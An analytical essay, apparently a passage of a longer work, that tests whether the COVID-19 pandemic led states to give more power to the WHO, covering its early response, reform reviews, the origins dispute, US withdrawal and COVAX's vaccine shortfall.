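# COVID-19, the WHO Pandemic Agreement and whether crises strengthen central international bodies

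## The prediction and the WHO's powers before 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) has been the United Nations agency for health since 1948. COVID-19, the disease caused by a new coronavirus that doctors first noticed in the Chinese city of Wuhan, spread across the world in early 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by WHO member states, reported more than three million confirmed deaths by late April 2021 and projected that the world economy would have lost $10 trillion of output by the end of that year. Governments then spent years on the rules for the next pandemic. They amended the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks, and in May 2025 they adopted a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which is not yet in force. The United States, the WHO's largest funder, left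 the organization.

Many people expect catastrophes to lead states to hand power to a central international body. COVID-19 is a good test of this prediction because it was severe and recent, and because a central body for health, the WHO, already existed when it struck.

### The prediction

In the strongest form of the argument, governments guard their freedom of action in quiet years because the harm from acting alone is abstract and in the future. In a disaster, that harm becomes deaths and lost income that no government could have prevented by itself. The disaster also weakens the people who had blocked change, so a minister who opposed foreign inspectors last year has a harder case to make while the hospitals are full. Leaders need to show that they will not let the disaster happen again, so they grant a central body powers they would have refused it a year earlier. The powers tend to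 last because undoing them takes another round of negotiation.

The usual evidence for the prediction comes from the 1940s. Lawrence Gostin, a health lawyer at Georgetown University, pointed out in Scientific American's *COVID Pushed Global Health Institutions to Their Limits* that the United Nations and the WHO both came out of the Second World War, and that it took a world war to build the political consensus for a global health agency. In *COVID-19 shows why united action is needed*, Michel and Ghebreyesus (2021) called the pandemic the biggest challenge to the world since the 1940s, recalled that leaders had responded to the devastation of that time by building the multilateral system, and proposed a pandemic treaty as the equivalent response to COVID-19. Charles Michel was then President of the European Council, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus had been the WHO's Director-General since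 2017. 24 national leaders signed with them, though not those of the United States or China. The Independent Panel instead called COVID-19 "the 21st century's Chernobyl moment", after the explosion of a Soviet nuclear reactor in 1986. Helen Clark, the former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired the panel, directly linked that comparison to new powers for the WHO in Devex's *WHO 'needs more powers' says independent panel co-chair Helen Clark*.

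All of these people were campaigning, and urging states to do something is different from forecasting that they will. But their appeal to history implies a forecast. If the 1940s are a guide to the 2020s, a shock of this size should at least make large transfers of power much more likely.

There were reasons to doubt the prediction before anyone had tested it. The panel counted at least 11 high-level commissions since the 2009 influenza pandemic, which had produced 16 reports. Many of those reports recommended a stronger WHO with more secure funding, but states never carried out most of the recommendations. The panel described a cycle of panic and neglect, in which attention fades as soon as the outbreak does. Each step of the mechanism could also have the opposite effect. A government that could not buy masks in an emergency may conclude that it should make its own. The central body may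 take the blame for the disaster, which would make reform harder to argue for. By March 2022 Gostin, who wanted bold reform and thought it still possible, was writing that the pandemic had so far fractured global solidarity instead of bringing significant change.

Whether crises strengthen central international bodies matters to people who think about AI governance because some of them expect an AI disaster to produce a strong international body for AI. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared one central organization with a patchwork of smaller ones and expected the patchwork to persist for the time being. Drafting a design for a central body and waiting for a disaster makes some sense if disasters reliably end such patchworks, but otherwise the waiting wastes time.

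### Five indicators

Centralization is a lasting shift of legal powers, money, members or tasks from states and scattered bodies to one international body. It comes in degrees. Cihon and colleagues consider world trade highly centralized, because most of it falls under the World Trade Organization, and environmental policy much less centralized, because it is split among hundreds of separate agreements.

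Comparing five things before and after a crisis is enough to show whether the crisis moved a body along that range. *Powers* are what the body may decide without the consent of the state concerned. *Duties* are what states owe under its rules and what happens to a state that fails to meet them. *Money* is the income the body can direct itself, excluding funds that come with a donor's instructions. *Membership* is who belongs. *Share of the work* is how much the body does compared with everyone else in its field.

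The five readings may not move together, and a gain in one sometimes lowers another. Cihon and colleagues describe this as a dilemma of breadth and depth, because strict rules keep some states out and rules mild enough for everyone tend to require little. A treaty with real obligations might therefore raise the reading on duties and lower the one on membership, so it is better to keep the five readings separate than to add them into a score.

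### Who sits where, and how the WHO makes law

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) divides the organization into three organs. The World Health Assembly is the yearly meeting of the member states. Each member sends up to three delegates and has one vote, whatever its population or dues. The Assembly approves the budget, adopts treaties and regulations, and appoints the Director-General. It also elects 34 members, each of which designates one person to serve on the Executive Board. The Board meets at least twice a year, prepares the Assembly's agenda and nominates the Director-General. The Secretariat is the permanent staff under the Director-General, and it may not take instructions from any government. When newspapers report that "the WHO" has failed to act, they may mean the staff in Geneva or the governments that jointly direct them through the Assembly, and the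 difference matters for deciding who was responsible.

The organization is also less unified than its name suggests, because the Director-General does not choose the heads of its regional offices. The Board appoints each regional director in agreement with a committee of the region's own governments.

Under the IHR, when an outbreak looks dangerous enough, the Director-General convenes an emergency committee of outside experts from a standing roster. The committee hears from the affected state and advises on whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alarm the rules provided for in 2019. The Director-General then decides.

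States make law through the WHO in two main ways. The first is a treaty, which the Assembly can adopt by a two-thirds vote on any matter within the organization's competence. The treaty binds only members that later accept it through their own constitutional procedures, which often means a vote in parliament. Members promise to take some action on acceptance within eighteen months, but a member that decides against the treaty only has to give the Director-General its reasons. The Assembly adopted the WHO's convention on tobacco control this way.

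The Assembly can adopt regulations by an ordinary majority of members present and voting. Unlike a treaty, a regulation then binds every member by default, except those that reject it or enter reservations before a deadline. Regulations cover a narrower range of subjects than treaties, because the constitution limits them to five topics, including quarantine and other procedures against the international spread of disease, the naming of diseases, and standards for medicines in international trade. The Assembly has used regulations for outbreaks since 1951. It rewrote the rules thoroughly in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003 led members to conclude a decade of slow talks, and the new version took effect in 2007.

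Neither way allows a majority to bind a state that objects in time. Amending the constitution does, at least on paper, because an amendment comes into force for all members once two-thirds of them have accepted it. In practice this route is very slow. The Assembly adopted a change to the article on suspending members in 1965, and it has still not come into force.

### The WHO in 2019

The WHO's Director-General could declare an international emergency over the objections of the country where the outbreak began. This was a significant power, because a declaration can reduce a country's trade and visitor numbers. One declaration, for polio, had been in force since 2014. After declaring an emergency, however, the Director-General could only recommend measures on matters such as travel and screening, and states were free to ignore them. The WHO could ask a government to confirm a report of an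 outbreak, but Gostin noted in Scientific American that it had no power to verify the government's answer or to enter a country for a scientific investigation. It could provide emergency aid only if the government requested or accepted it. The Independent Panel added that the 2005 rules, despite creating new duties, set conditions that the Director-General had to meet before acting on an emergency, rather than letting the WHO act immediately and on its own.

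The IHR legally obliged states to notify the WHO of dangerous outbreaks, share information, avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, and maintain basic capacities for detecting and handling disease. States graded themselves on those capacities, and the world average was 64 out of 100. Only two-thirds of countries reported having the full legislation and financing in place. It is unclear how informative the grades were, since the panel found that no existing measure of preparedness had predicted how countries would fare against COVID-19.

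The WHO had almost no enforcement powers. The only penalty in its constitution is that the Assembly may suspend a member's vote and the services it receives, either for unpaid dues or "in other exceptional circumstances". There are no fines or trade measures. Suspending services to a country during an epidemic would also make little sense, because every other country has an interest in the WHO working there.

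The WHO is funded by assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues that the Assembly apportions among members, and by voluntary contributions, which are gifts from governments, foundations and others, mostly for purposes the donor picks. According to the WHO's *Seventieth World Health Assembly update, 24 May*, dues supplied almost all of the organization's funding in its early decades. By 2019 they supplied $490 million out of a total revenue of $3,116 million, or about 16 percent. A further $92 million came through the account for the most flexible gifts. The WHO therefore had wide discretion over a little under a fifth of its revenue, which agrees with Gostin's figure of less than 20 percent. According to Gostin, staff could not set global priorities or hire for the long term because a donor might move on to another cause the following year.

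*Membership.* The WHO was strongest on this measure. The United Nations' treaty record, *Constitution of the World Health Organization*, lists 194 parties, including every large power. According to Gostin, only Liechtenstein and Taiwan were not members, Taiwan because of the United Nations' policy on China. The WHO therefore had nearly universal membership but, as the entries on powers and duties show, could compel almost nothing. This looks like the dilemma of Cihon and colleagues in its purest form.

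*Share of health aid.* The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, tracks health aid to poorer countries. Its *Investing in Pandemic Preparedness* (2020) puts the 2019 total at $41 billion, of which just 1 percent went to preparing for pandemics. IHME's *United Nations agencies* attributes $2.5 billion to the WHO, about 6 percent of that total. UNICEF, the children's agency, provided slightly more. Spending is a crude measure and probably understates the WHO's role, because naming diseases, setting standards and warning of outbreaks cost little compared with buying medicines, and no other body had the same legal standing to do them. But the figures do show that the WHO was one fairly modest organization among many, well before the pandemic brought new ones.

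### What would confirm or refute the prediction

With a baseline for 2019, one can say beforehand what a success for the prediction would look like.

| Indicator | WHO in 2019 | What a lasting rise would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Declares emergencies; gives non-binding advice | A right to investigate, or to issue orders, without the state's consent |
| Duties | Binding duties to report and prepare; almost no enforcement | New duties in force for most states, with outside checks or penalties |
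| Money | About 16 percent of revenue from dues | More income under the WHO's own control, years after the emergency |
| Membership | 194 states | Little room to rise; the test is whether members stay |
| Share of the work | About 6 percent of health aid | Tasks moving to the WHO from states or other bodies |

A lasting rise in the WHO's powers or enforcement, with funding and membership at least holding steady, would clearly confirm the prediction. Flat or falling measures would count against it, as would a burst of new activity that went mainly to other organizations. A mixed result, such as new duties on paper alongside the loss of an important member, would be harder to interpret. A fair assessment would then report which measures rose and which fell, and give most weight to powers and enforcement, because the prediction is about those.

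The prediction includes the word "lasting" because a jump in revenue during a crisis can be mistaken for centralization. In 2020 the WHO's revenue rose by 38 percent, to $4,299 million, but nearly all of the new money came from voluntary contributions. The share from dues fell to 11 percent, which left the organization more dependent on its donors.

Timing can also mislead in the other direction, because international law is slow. Cihon and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Finding no change in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against the prediction than finding none in 2036 would be. A comparison of before and after also doesn't prove what caused a change. Member states had already raised their dues by 3 percent for 2018 and 2019, and they might have kept raising them without a pandemic.

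A single case can only shift the odds on the claim that catastrophes make centralization likely. One clear failure would refute the stronger claim that every catastrophe centralizes authority, but hardly anyone believes that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a believer expects a stronger central body after 80 percent of severe crises and a sceptic expects one after 30 percent. The believer then gives a failure a 20 percent chance and the sceptic gives it 70 percent. After one failure, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should give the believer's view about a 22 percent chance of being right. That is a large shift for one observation, but 22 percent is still a respectable chance.

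The case is also distinctive because it involved a disease, a period of rivalry between the United States and China, and a health agency that already existed. One might expect the existing agency to make the prediction more likely to hold, since states had only to strengthen it and did not have to go through the long process of founding a new one. It may equally have made the prediction less likely to hold, because an existing body can be blamed for the disaster.

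If the WHO did not gain power after COVID-19, defenders of the prediction may reply that the pandemic was not severe enough. That could be true, and Gostin's remark about needing a world war suggests the same. But they would have to say in advance how severe a crisis must be, because otherwise they could dismiss any failed prediction by saying the disaster was too small. The leaders who signed the 2021 appeal did commit themselves on severity when they ranked the pandemic as the gravest challenge since the 1940s, the decade in which the WHO was founded.

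## How the WHO was judged for its early response

A disaster gives states a reason to strengthen a central body if they think it failed because it lacked power, but a reason to weaken it if they think it had enough power and used it badly. After COVID-19, governments disagreed about which was true of the WHO, and much of the argument was over the roughly ten weeks from 31 December 2019 to 11 March 2020.

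### The first ten weeks

Hospitals in Wuhan admitted patients with unexplained pneumonia in December 2019. By 27 December a Chinese company, Vision Medicals, had pieced together most of the genome of a new virus that resembled SARS, according to the Associated Press's *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). The investigation drew on leaked recordings of internal WHO meetings. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the cases, many of which seemed linked to the Huanan seafood market.

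According to the Independent Panel, the WHO learned of the outbreak the next day by three routes. Its office in China noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission. A translated news story reached its headquarters through ProMED, a disease-alert service. Taiwan's disease control agency, which had also seen the news, emailed to ask for more information. None of these was a notification from the Chinese government, though early accounts did not make this clear. In its April 2020 timeline, the WHO (2020) wrote only that the Wuhan commission had "reported" a cluster of cases. In May, Medical Xpress (2020) wrote in *Timeline of WHO's role in the coronavirus pandemic* that China had reported the cluster to the WHO. In a fuller timeline that June, the WHO (2020) explained that its staff had found the commission's statement on a website.

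The WHO asked China for details on 1 and 2 January. On 3 January it formally requested verification under the IHR, and Chinese officials described 44 cases to it that day. It alerted all member governments on 5 January.

China was much slower to share the genome. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded it by 2 January, and two other government laboratories had by 5 January. But the National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai published the sequence anyway on 11 January, and the government laboratories released theirs a day later. According to the Associated Press, China then took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed data on patients.

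The most important open question in January 2020 was whether the virus spread between people. On 14 January Chinese health officials warned of a major public health event in a closed conference call, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. The same day, WHO staff said at a press briefing that limited human-to-human transmission was "certainly possible", but the WHO also passed on in a tweet the Chinese authorities' finding of "no clear evidence" of such transmission. Critics remembered the tweet much better than the briefing. Chinese experts confirmed on television on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and the WHO's regional office said the next day that this was now very clear.

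Tedros convened the emergency committee on 22 January. Its members could not agree that day, and on 23 January, as Wuhan went into lockdown, they split evenly. Several thought they had too little information for a yes-or-no decision, with no intermediate level of warning available. Tedros accepted their advice to wait. He met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January, then reconvened the committee and declared a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The committee advised against travel restrictions.

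Most governments did little for the next month. On 4 February Tedros told the Executive Board that there was still a "window of opportunity", with only 176 cases outside China. On 11 March, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, he called the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal force, because the IHR neither used nor defined it. The emergency declaration of 30 January was already the highest alarm he could raise. The Independent Panel nevertheless found that many countries acted in earnest only after he used the word, by which time many already had outbreaks.

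### Was the WHO too slow?

The WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier. The panel judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, and the rules left the final decision to the Director-General, whatever his committee advised. Tedros used that discretion in July 2022 to declare an emergency over mpox without a consensus in the committee. The delay in January 2020 was therefore his judgement, though half of the outside experts shared it. The WHO replies that the experts had limited information and only two options.

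The week's delay may have mattered. According to the Associated Press' account of later Chinese data, the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January, doubling about every four days. At that average pace, infections would have tripled or quadrupled in a week. But an earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had acted on it, and few acted on the one made on 30 January. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and blamed national governments, which were free to wait and see and often did, because waiting looked cheaper. It is unlikely that most of the governments that ignored the declaration on 30 January would have acted on one on 23 January.

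The WHO's messages about human-to-human transmission are a clearer case of poor judgement. The panel praised the WHO for spreading the first alert quickly, but thought it could also have told countries to assume that the virus was passing between people until evidence showed otherwise, because new respiratory viruses often spread this way. The WHO already had the power to give this advice. However, the panel added that the IHR encouraged the WHO to be cautious about going beyond the evidence, since it was used to advising on the balance of existing evidence and the rules put more weight on what states should avoid doing than on what they should do.

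### Was it too deferential to China?

In January the WHO publicly thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately", while its staff complained in private. In one of the meetings that the Associated Press heard, Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, said that "they're giving it to us 15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Michael Ryan, the head of emergencies, wanted to "shift gears" and press for more information, and predicted that people would blame the WHO if something went wrong.

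These recordings are the best evidence against the charge that the WHO colluded with China to hide the epidemic, because they show that its staff did not have the information they were accused of hiding. The Associated Press concluded that the staff praised China mainly to coax it into sharing more. The WHO cannot compel a government to share data and has few other ways to get it. It also needed China's consent to enter the country. Tedros and Xi agreed on 28 January that an international team would visit, but China gave its final approval only on 9 February, and the team started work on 16 February.

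Still, the WHO could have kept quiet about China's openness while it negotiated. Its lack of power explains why its staff wanted China's goodwill, but not why they made claims about China's speed that they had reason to doubt. Other governments had to decide how far to trust the figures from Wuhan, and the praise can only have made them more trusting. The IHR would also have allowed the WHO to share what it knew with other states if China had refused its offers of collaboration, but China never quite refused, and officials in the recordings accepted that it was technically meeting its obligations. When the recordings came out, the WHO replied that its staff had worked night and day to share information with all members equally and had held frank conversations with governments at all levels.

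It is hard to know whether a tougher approach would have worked. Public criticism might have shamed China into releasing data, or it might have ended the existing cooperation, as officials feared at the time. They also worried about what would happen to the Chinese scientists who had helped them.

### Travel, masks and airborne spread

On 31 January, the day after the WHO advised against travel restrictions, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. By 27 February, 38 countries had reported to the WHO that they were significantly restricting international traffic. The true number was probably higher, because this figure includes only the governments that reported. Border closures became nearly universal in the spring.

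The WHO advised against travel bans because they rarely keep a disease out for long, interrupt aid and trade, and penalise the country that reports an outbreak. The last is a serious argument, because a government that sees another country lose tourists and exports after reporting an outbreak has a reason to hide its own cases. Limiting such losses was one of the main purposes of the IHR, and the panel observed that the process around an emergency declaration was aimed more at preventing unwarranted restrictions than at getting states to respond. So the advice followed from the rules that governments had written as much as from anyone's judgement in January 2020.

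The WHO's advice against closing borders was not necessarily good advice for this virus. A government that closed its border early could gain something if it used the time to prepare, but probably gained little if it then did nothing. Governments that disagreed with the advice lost nothing by ignoring it, and so many did that the WHO lost some standing.

A lack of legal power does not excuse the WHO's slowness on masks and airborne spread. Gostin, who wanted a stronger WHO, wrote in Scientific American that it had been embarrassingly late to recommend masks and to acknowledge that people without symptoms could spread the virus and that the virus travelled in aerosols, the fine droplets that hang in the air. On 4 February WHO staff told the Executive Board that people without symptoms might shed the virus, but that this needed more study. On 28 March the WHO said on Twitter that COVID-19 was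 not airborne. It accepted only in July that airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms could not be ruled out. It did not advise governments to encourage masks among the general public until 5 June, two months after the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had done so.

The WHO argued in its defence that the evidence for masks outside hospitals was weak and that health workers needed the supply. Tedros had warned in early February of delays of four to six months for masks and protective suits, and by March manufacturers could meet only about 60 percent of the need. This shortage was a reason to ration medical masks or recommend cloth ones, but it had no bearing on how the virus spread.

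More money and authority might not have prevented these mistakes. Gostin pointed out that the CDC, with about five times the WHO's budget, also made serious errors about airborne spread, people without symptoms and masks. Scientists in several agencies shared the same assumptions about how respiratory viruses spread, and a central body that is wrong can mislead more countries at once.

### What the reviews recommended

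In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked for an evaluation of the international response, and two reviews reported a year later. The Independent Panel, led by Helen Clark and the former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, examined the whole system. A separate expert committee examined how the IHR had worked.

In its short summary, the Independent Panel said the alert system was "too slow — and too meek" and the WHO was under-powered. It recommended that the Assembly let the WHO publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without the approval of the government concerned. It also wanted every country to give investigators samples, standing visas and short-notice access to outbreak sites. Under its proposals, the Director-General would serve a single seven-year term, and so would never need re-election votes from governments he or she might have to criticize. Compulsory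 dues would rise to cover two-thirds of the WHO's base budget.

Those changes would have given the WHO much more power and money, but the panel, which made the best-known case for a stronger WHO, proposed placing much of the new money and political authority elsewhere. A Global Health Threats Council would keep up political pressure between emergencies and hold governments to account. Presidents and prime ministers would lead the council, its members would include both states and non-state actors, and the United Nations General Assembly would endorse the membership. A new financing facility would raise $5 billion to $10 billion a year for preparedness, with up to $100 billion available at short notice in a pandemic, and the council would decide where that money went. The panel also thought the WHO should mostly stay out of buying and delivering supplies.

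The committee on the regulations was more cautious in the WHO's *Report of the Review Committee* (2021). It thought most of the existing rules were sound and the larger failure was in carrying them out, since many states had not built the capacities they had promised and the WHO had not fully used its powers. It proposed that countries regularly review each other's preparedness, and that the WHO have a new kind of warning for events that did not yet meet the test for an international emergency. Such a warning would have suited the situation on 23 January, when the Emergency Committee was split over whether to declare an emergency.

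The two reviews led to somewhat different remedies. States had to rewrite the rules if they were too weak, but if states had ignored adequate rules, they might ignore new ones too unless someone checked compliance. Both reviews supported a new pandemic treaty. The Independent Panel hoped states would adopt it within six months, but they took four years. States have adopted few of the reviews' other proposals in full. In 2024 they agreed on a second level of alarm, but put it above the existing one, and they did not give the WHO the right to enter a country without its consent.

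### The dispute over the virus's origin

The Assembly also asked the WHO in May 2020 to help find the source of the virus. The WHO needed China's agreement on the terms of the inquiry, which it got that July. The international team did not reach Wuhan until January 2021, a year after the authorities closed and cleaned the market.

The team worked jointly with Chinese scientists, who presented much of the data. They had identified 174 people who fell ill in December 2019. Of those with a known history, about a third had a link to the Huanan market, 23 percent to another market, and 45 percent to no market. This was consistent both with the virus jumping from animals at the Huanan market and with an infected person bringing it there. In its March 2021 report, the joint team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" and spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely", but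 did not identify the source. Tedros, whom critics accused of deferring to China, said on the day of publication that the possibility of a laboratory accident needed more investigation. In July 2021 China rejected his plan for a second phase of the investigation, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

The WHO then set up a standing group of 27 scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). It met 52 times before publishing the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), which considered four explanations. The group found no new evidence that frozen food had carried the virus to Wuhan, and no evidence favouring deliberate genetic manipulation over natural change. Most of the published evidence supported a third explanation, spread from animals. But the group could not rule out the fourth, an accident during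 research, because it had not seen the health records of laboratory staff or the documents on safety in Wuhan's laboratories.

The WHO (2025) said in a news release that it had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety conditions in the laboratories, but China had not shared them. These gaps affected both the animal-origin and laboratory-origin explanations. To confirm an animal origin, investigators would need to trace wildlife from the market back to the farms and traders that supplied it, and the group had no such study. Much of this evidence may no longer exist. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins* traced China's freeze on meaningful research into the virus's origins to the first weeks of the outbreak, and attributed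 it partly to infighting among Chinese scientists and officials.

SAGO asked Germany and the United States, as well as China, for information, including the data behind government reports on the virus's origins. It had not received everything it needed from the three governments when it published its report. Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked SAGO to leave their names off the report, as did a fourth who resigned that month.

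Without the data, people could draw different conclusions about the virus's origin. In *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, 23 of the group's original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence pointed to an animal source, but that they could not be certain when, where or how the virus reached people. The White House's page *Lab Leak* (2025) had already argued that it came from a laboratory. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reported that the July 2026 release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, revived the argument again.

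Uncertainty about the virus's origin made reform harder. The most urgent new rules would cover farms and markets if the virus came from the wildlife trade, or laboratories if it came from research. Gostin wanted a future treaty to include both, which is sensible while the origin is unknown. But a government that is sure of one origin has less reason to support rules aimed at the other, and one that fears blame has a reason to resist inspections of either kind.

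### More authority or less

On 14 April 2020 President Donald Trump suspended US funding for the WHO. He accused it of mismanaging the outbreak and covering up its spread, and singled out its opposition to travel restrictions. In May he gave it 30 days to commit to major improvements, but less than two weeks later he announced that the United States was ending the relationship. In July the United States gave formal notice of its withdrawal, to take effect a year later.

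Gostin started from some of the same facts, writing in Scientific American that most countries disliked Trump's decision but that many thought he had a legitimate grievance, because China had reported its cases late and then blocked an independent investigation. Gostin thought the remedy was to give the WHO the power to check a government's reports and enter its territory.

The two men disagreed about what the WHO would do with more power. If its leaders favour Beijing, they would be expected to leave an inspection right unused when the outbreak is in China, and perhaps to use it elsewhere. If they were polite because they had no leverage, they would be expected to behave differently once they had some. The leaked recordings support the second explanation, since officials wanted more from China than they could get. They do not prove it, because the WHO has never had an inspection right to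 use.

Cutting US funds was an odd remedy for the failures that came from the WHO's lack of power. It did nothing to make China release data, and losing its largest funder would make the WHO depend more on its remaining members, including China. The best argument for the cut is that a state with one vote among 194 has few other ways to force change, and that threatening to leave is a large donor's strongest option. But a threat works only if the other side has time to meet the demands, and Trump announced the break with the WHO before his own deadline had passed.

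President Joe Biden reversed the US withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, before the notice period had ended. The WHO's record in early 2020 was the same as when the US gave notice in July, but the president had changed. The withdrawal that took effect in 2026 began only after another change of president.

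## Vaccine nationalism and the shortfall of COVAX

In April 2020, the month Trump suspended US funding for the WHO, the WHO and several partners launched COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines jointly and share them among countries. According to Gavi's *What was the COVAX Facility?*, 195 countries and territories eventually joined as participants or donors. Most governments that could afford it also bought vaccines for themselves, and they usually got their doses first. This was vaccine nationalism, in which a state uses advance purchases or export controls to secure supplies for its own population before others.

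The WHO ran COVAX with other organisations. It advised on vaccine policy and on how to divide the doses, while Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, handled the purchasing. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations supported research, and UNICEF organised much of the delivery. So even if COVAX had worked perfectly, most of the new money and buying power would have gone to bodies other than the WHO.

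### How COVAX was meant to work

In September 2020, Seth Berkley, then Gavi's chief executive, described the plan in *COVAX explained* (Berkley, 2020). Richer countries would pay for their own doses, while donors would pay for 92 poorer countries through a separate fund, so that the richer countries' payments would not subsidise anyone else. By that month, donors had given about $700 million of the $2 billion that the fund needed by the end of the year.

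COVAX would use the money to order several vaccines before anyone knew which ones worked, and to help manufacturers expand their factories before regulators had approved any vaccine. Berkley put the chance of success at about 20 percent for a vaccine already in human trials and 7 percent for one at an earlier stage. COVAX was backing eight vaccines in human trials and one at an earlier stage. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 84 percent, compared with 20 percent for a government that had ordered a single vaccine in trials.

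Once a vaccine was approved, every participant would receive doses at the same rate, in proportion to its population. According to Health Policy Watch's *Binding commitments to the COVAX Facility trickle in*, countries would first get enough for the 3 percent of their people most at risk, and then enough for 20 percent. Richer countries could order doses for up to half of their people, but none would receive enough for more than 20 percent until the others in the group had been offered that much. COVAX would hold back about 5 percent of doses for sudden outbreaks and for people such as refugees.

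COVAX's target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. A white paper by Gavi (2023) divides this into 950 million for donor-funded countries, up to 950 million for self-financing countries, and up to 100 million for humanitarian use.

### Why rich states joined and also bought directly

A government could not vaccinate all its adults quickly through COVAX because of the 20 percent ceiling, and it would also have had to wait its turn alongside countries that had paid nothing. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* recounts that European Union officials at first advised member states not to join, expecting "higher prices and later supplies". The EU joined in September 2020 but kept buying vaccines jointly for its own members.

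Gavi let rich countries join COVAX while keeping their own vaccine deals. In Devex's *Gavi launches tool to ensure equitable access to coronavirus vaccine*, Berkley said that these countries could use COVAX to hedge against having backed the wrong vaccine. One of COVAX's two payment plans suited them because it let them refuse particular vaccines, for $3.10 per dose up front plus a guarantee of $0.40 per dose. Under the other plan, a country committed to buying whatever vaccine it was allocated and paid $1.60 per dose up front. Both plans cost little for insurance in a pandemic. A country of 10 million people ordering two doses for a fifth of its population would pay $6.4 million in advance under the committed plan, or $12.4 million under the plan with the right to refuse, with a further $1.6 million guaranteed.

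This openness probably helped bring in rich countries, whose orders COVAX needed to bargain with manufacturers. But it also let governments join COVAX without limiting what they could buy elsewhere. The best plan for a rich country was to use its own contracts for early supply and COVAX as a backup.

Buying early made sense for each individual government. The first doses go to old people and health workers, so they save the most lives. *The Impact of the Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign on All-Cause Mortality* (Agrawal, Sood and Whaley, 2023) estimated that vaccinating one more person prevented about ten times as many deaths at the start of a campaign as it did once 80 percent of people had been vaccinated. Leaders also answered to voters at home, who would notice if older people abroad were vaccinated first. Governments faced no penalty for buying ahead, because COVAX "lacked binding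 mechanisms" to enforce its allocation rules (*Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats*).

An example with invented numbers shows why goodwill might not have been enough. Suppose ten countries are equal in size and wealth, and factories can make 100 million early doses. If all ten pool their orders, each gets 10 million. A country that signs its own contract moves up the queue and gets twice as many doses as a country in the pool. But each separate contract reduces total output by 3 million doses, because competing governments hold up each other's ingredients.

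If one of the ten countries buys first, there are 97 million doses to divide. The buyer gets 17.6 million, twice as much as the 8.8 million each of the other nine gets. If all ten buy first, output falls to 70 million and each gets 7 million. If nine buy first, the one that stays in the pool gets only 3.8 million.

| Doses for one country | The other nine pool | The other nine buy first |
|---|---|---|
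| It pools | 10 million | 3.8 million |
| It buys first | 17.6 million | 7 million |

Each country gets 10 million doses if all countries pool, but only 7 million if all hoard by buying first. Yet each country does better by buying first, whatever the others do. A government gains the most from buying first when it is certain the others will pool, so trust doesn't solve the problem. A penalty worth 8 million doses would solve it, because buying first would then never leave a country better off.

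Pooling was harder in practice because countries were not equally rich. Poor countries could not buy first, so a rich country could expect more early doses from a general scramble than from an equal pool. It therefore had little reason to accept a penalty that would have made pooling work. One counterargument is that infections abroad eventually return as imported cases and new variants. *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all* modelled international travel and found that sharing could be arranged without harming the regions that produce vaccines. But governments would have had to give up doses immediately for a later benefit spread across the world, so unsurprisingly few relied on this argument.

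### Orders and export controls

By 15 November 2020, before any vaccine had been approved on the basis of a large Western trial, governments and other buyers had reserved 7.48 billion doses from 13 manufacturers. According to a count by Anthony So and Joshua Woo of Johns Hopkins University, reported in Physician's Weekly, 51 percent of these doses were for high-income countries, which had 14 percent of the world's people. Canada had reserved nearly five full courses per person, according to CSPI's *A Glimmer of Hope for Equitable Global Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines*. Australia, Britain, Japan, the European Union and the United States had each reserved at least one course per person.

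COVAX then fell further behind. Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Weekly COVID Vaccine Research Update* (2021) counted 7.07 billion doses in confirmed purchases on 19 January 2021, of which high-income countries had 4.2 billion and COVAX 1.07 billion. In the 23 April edition, Taylor (2021) put the total at 8.9 billion and COVAX's share at 1.12 billion, so COVAX had made less than 3 percent of the new purchases in those three months. It did especially badly with mRNA vaccines. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had committed about 67 percent of their doses to high-income countries and Moderna about 80 percent, according to *Which roads lead to access?*. *Understanding the challenges to COVID-19 vaccines and treatment options* reports that Pfizer agreed to sell COVAX only 40 million doses and had delivered just over 1 million by mid-May 2021.

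Rich countries had fewer doses in early 2021 than these orders suggest. Many of the orders were for vaccines that might have failed, and most were for delivery months later. Canada had ordered the most doses per person, but by 11 March it had vaccinated only 7 percent of its people, which Duke Global Health Innovation Center ranked second to last in the G7 group of rich democracies. Early delivery mattered more in those months than the size of the order, and governments with vaccine factories on their territory had ways of getting it that Canada lacked.

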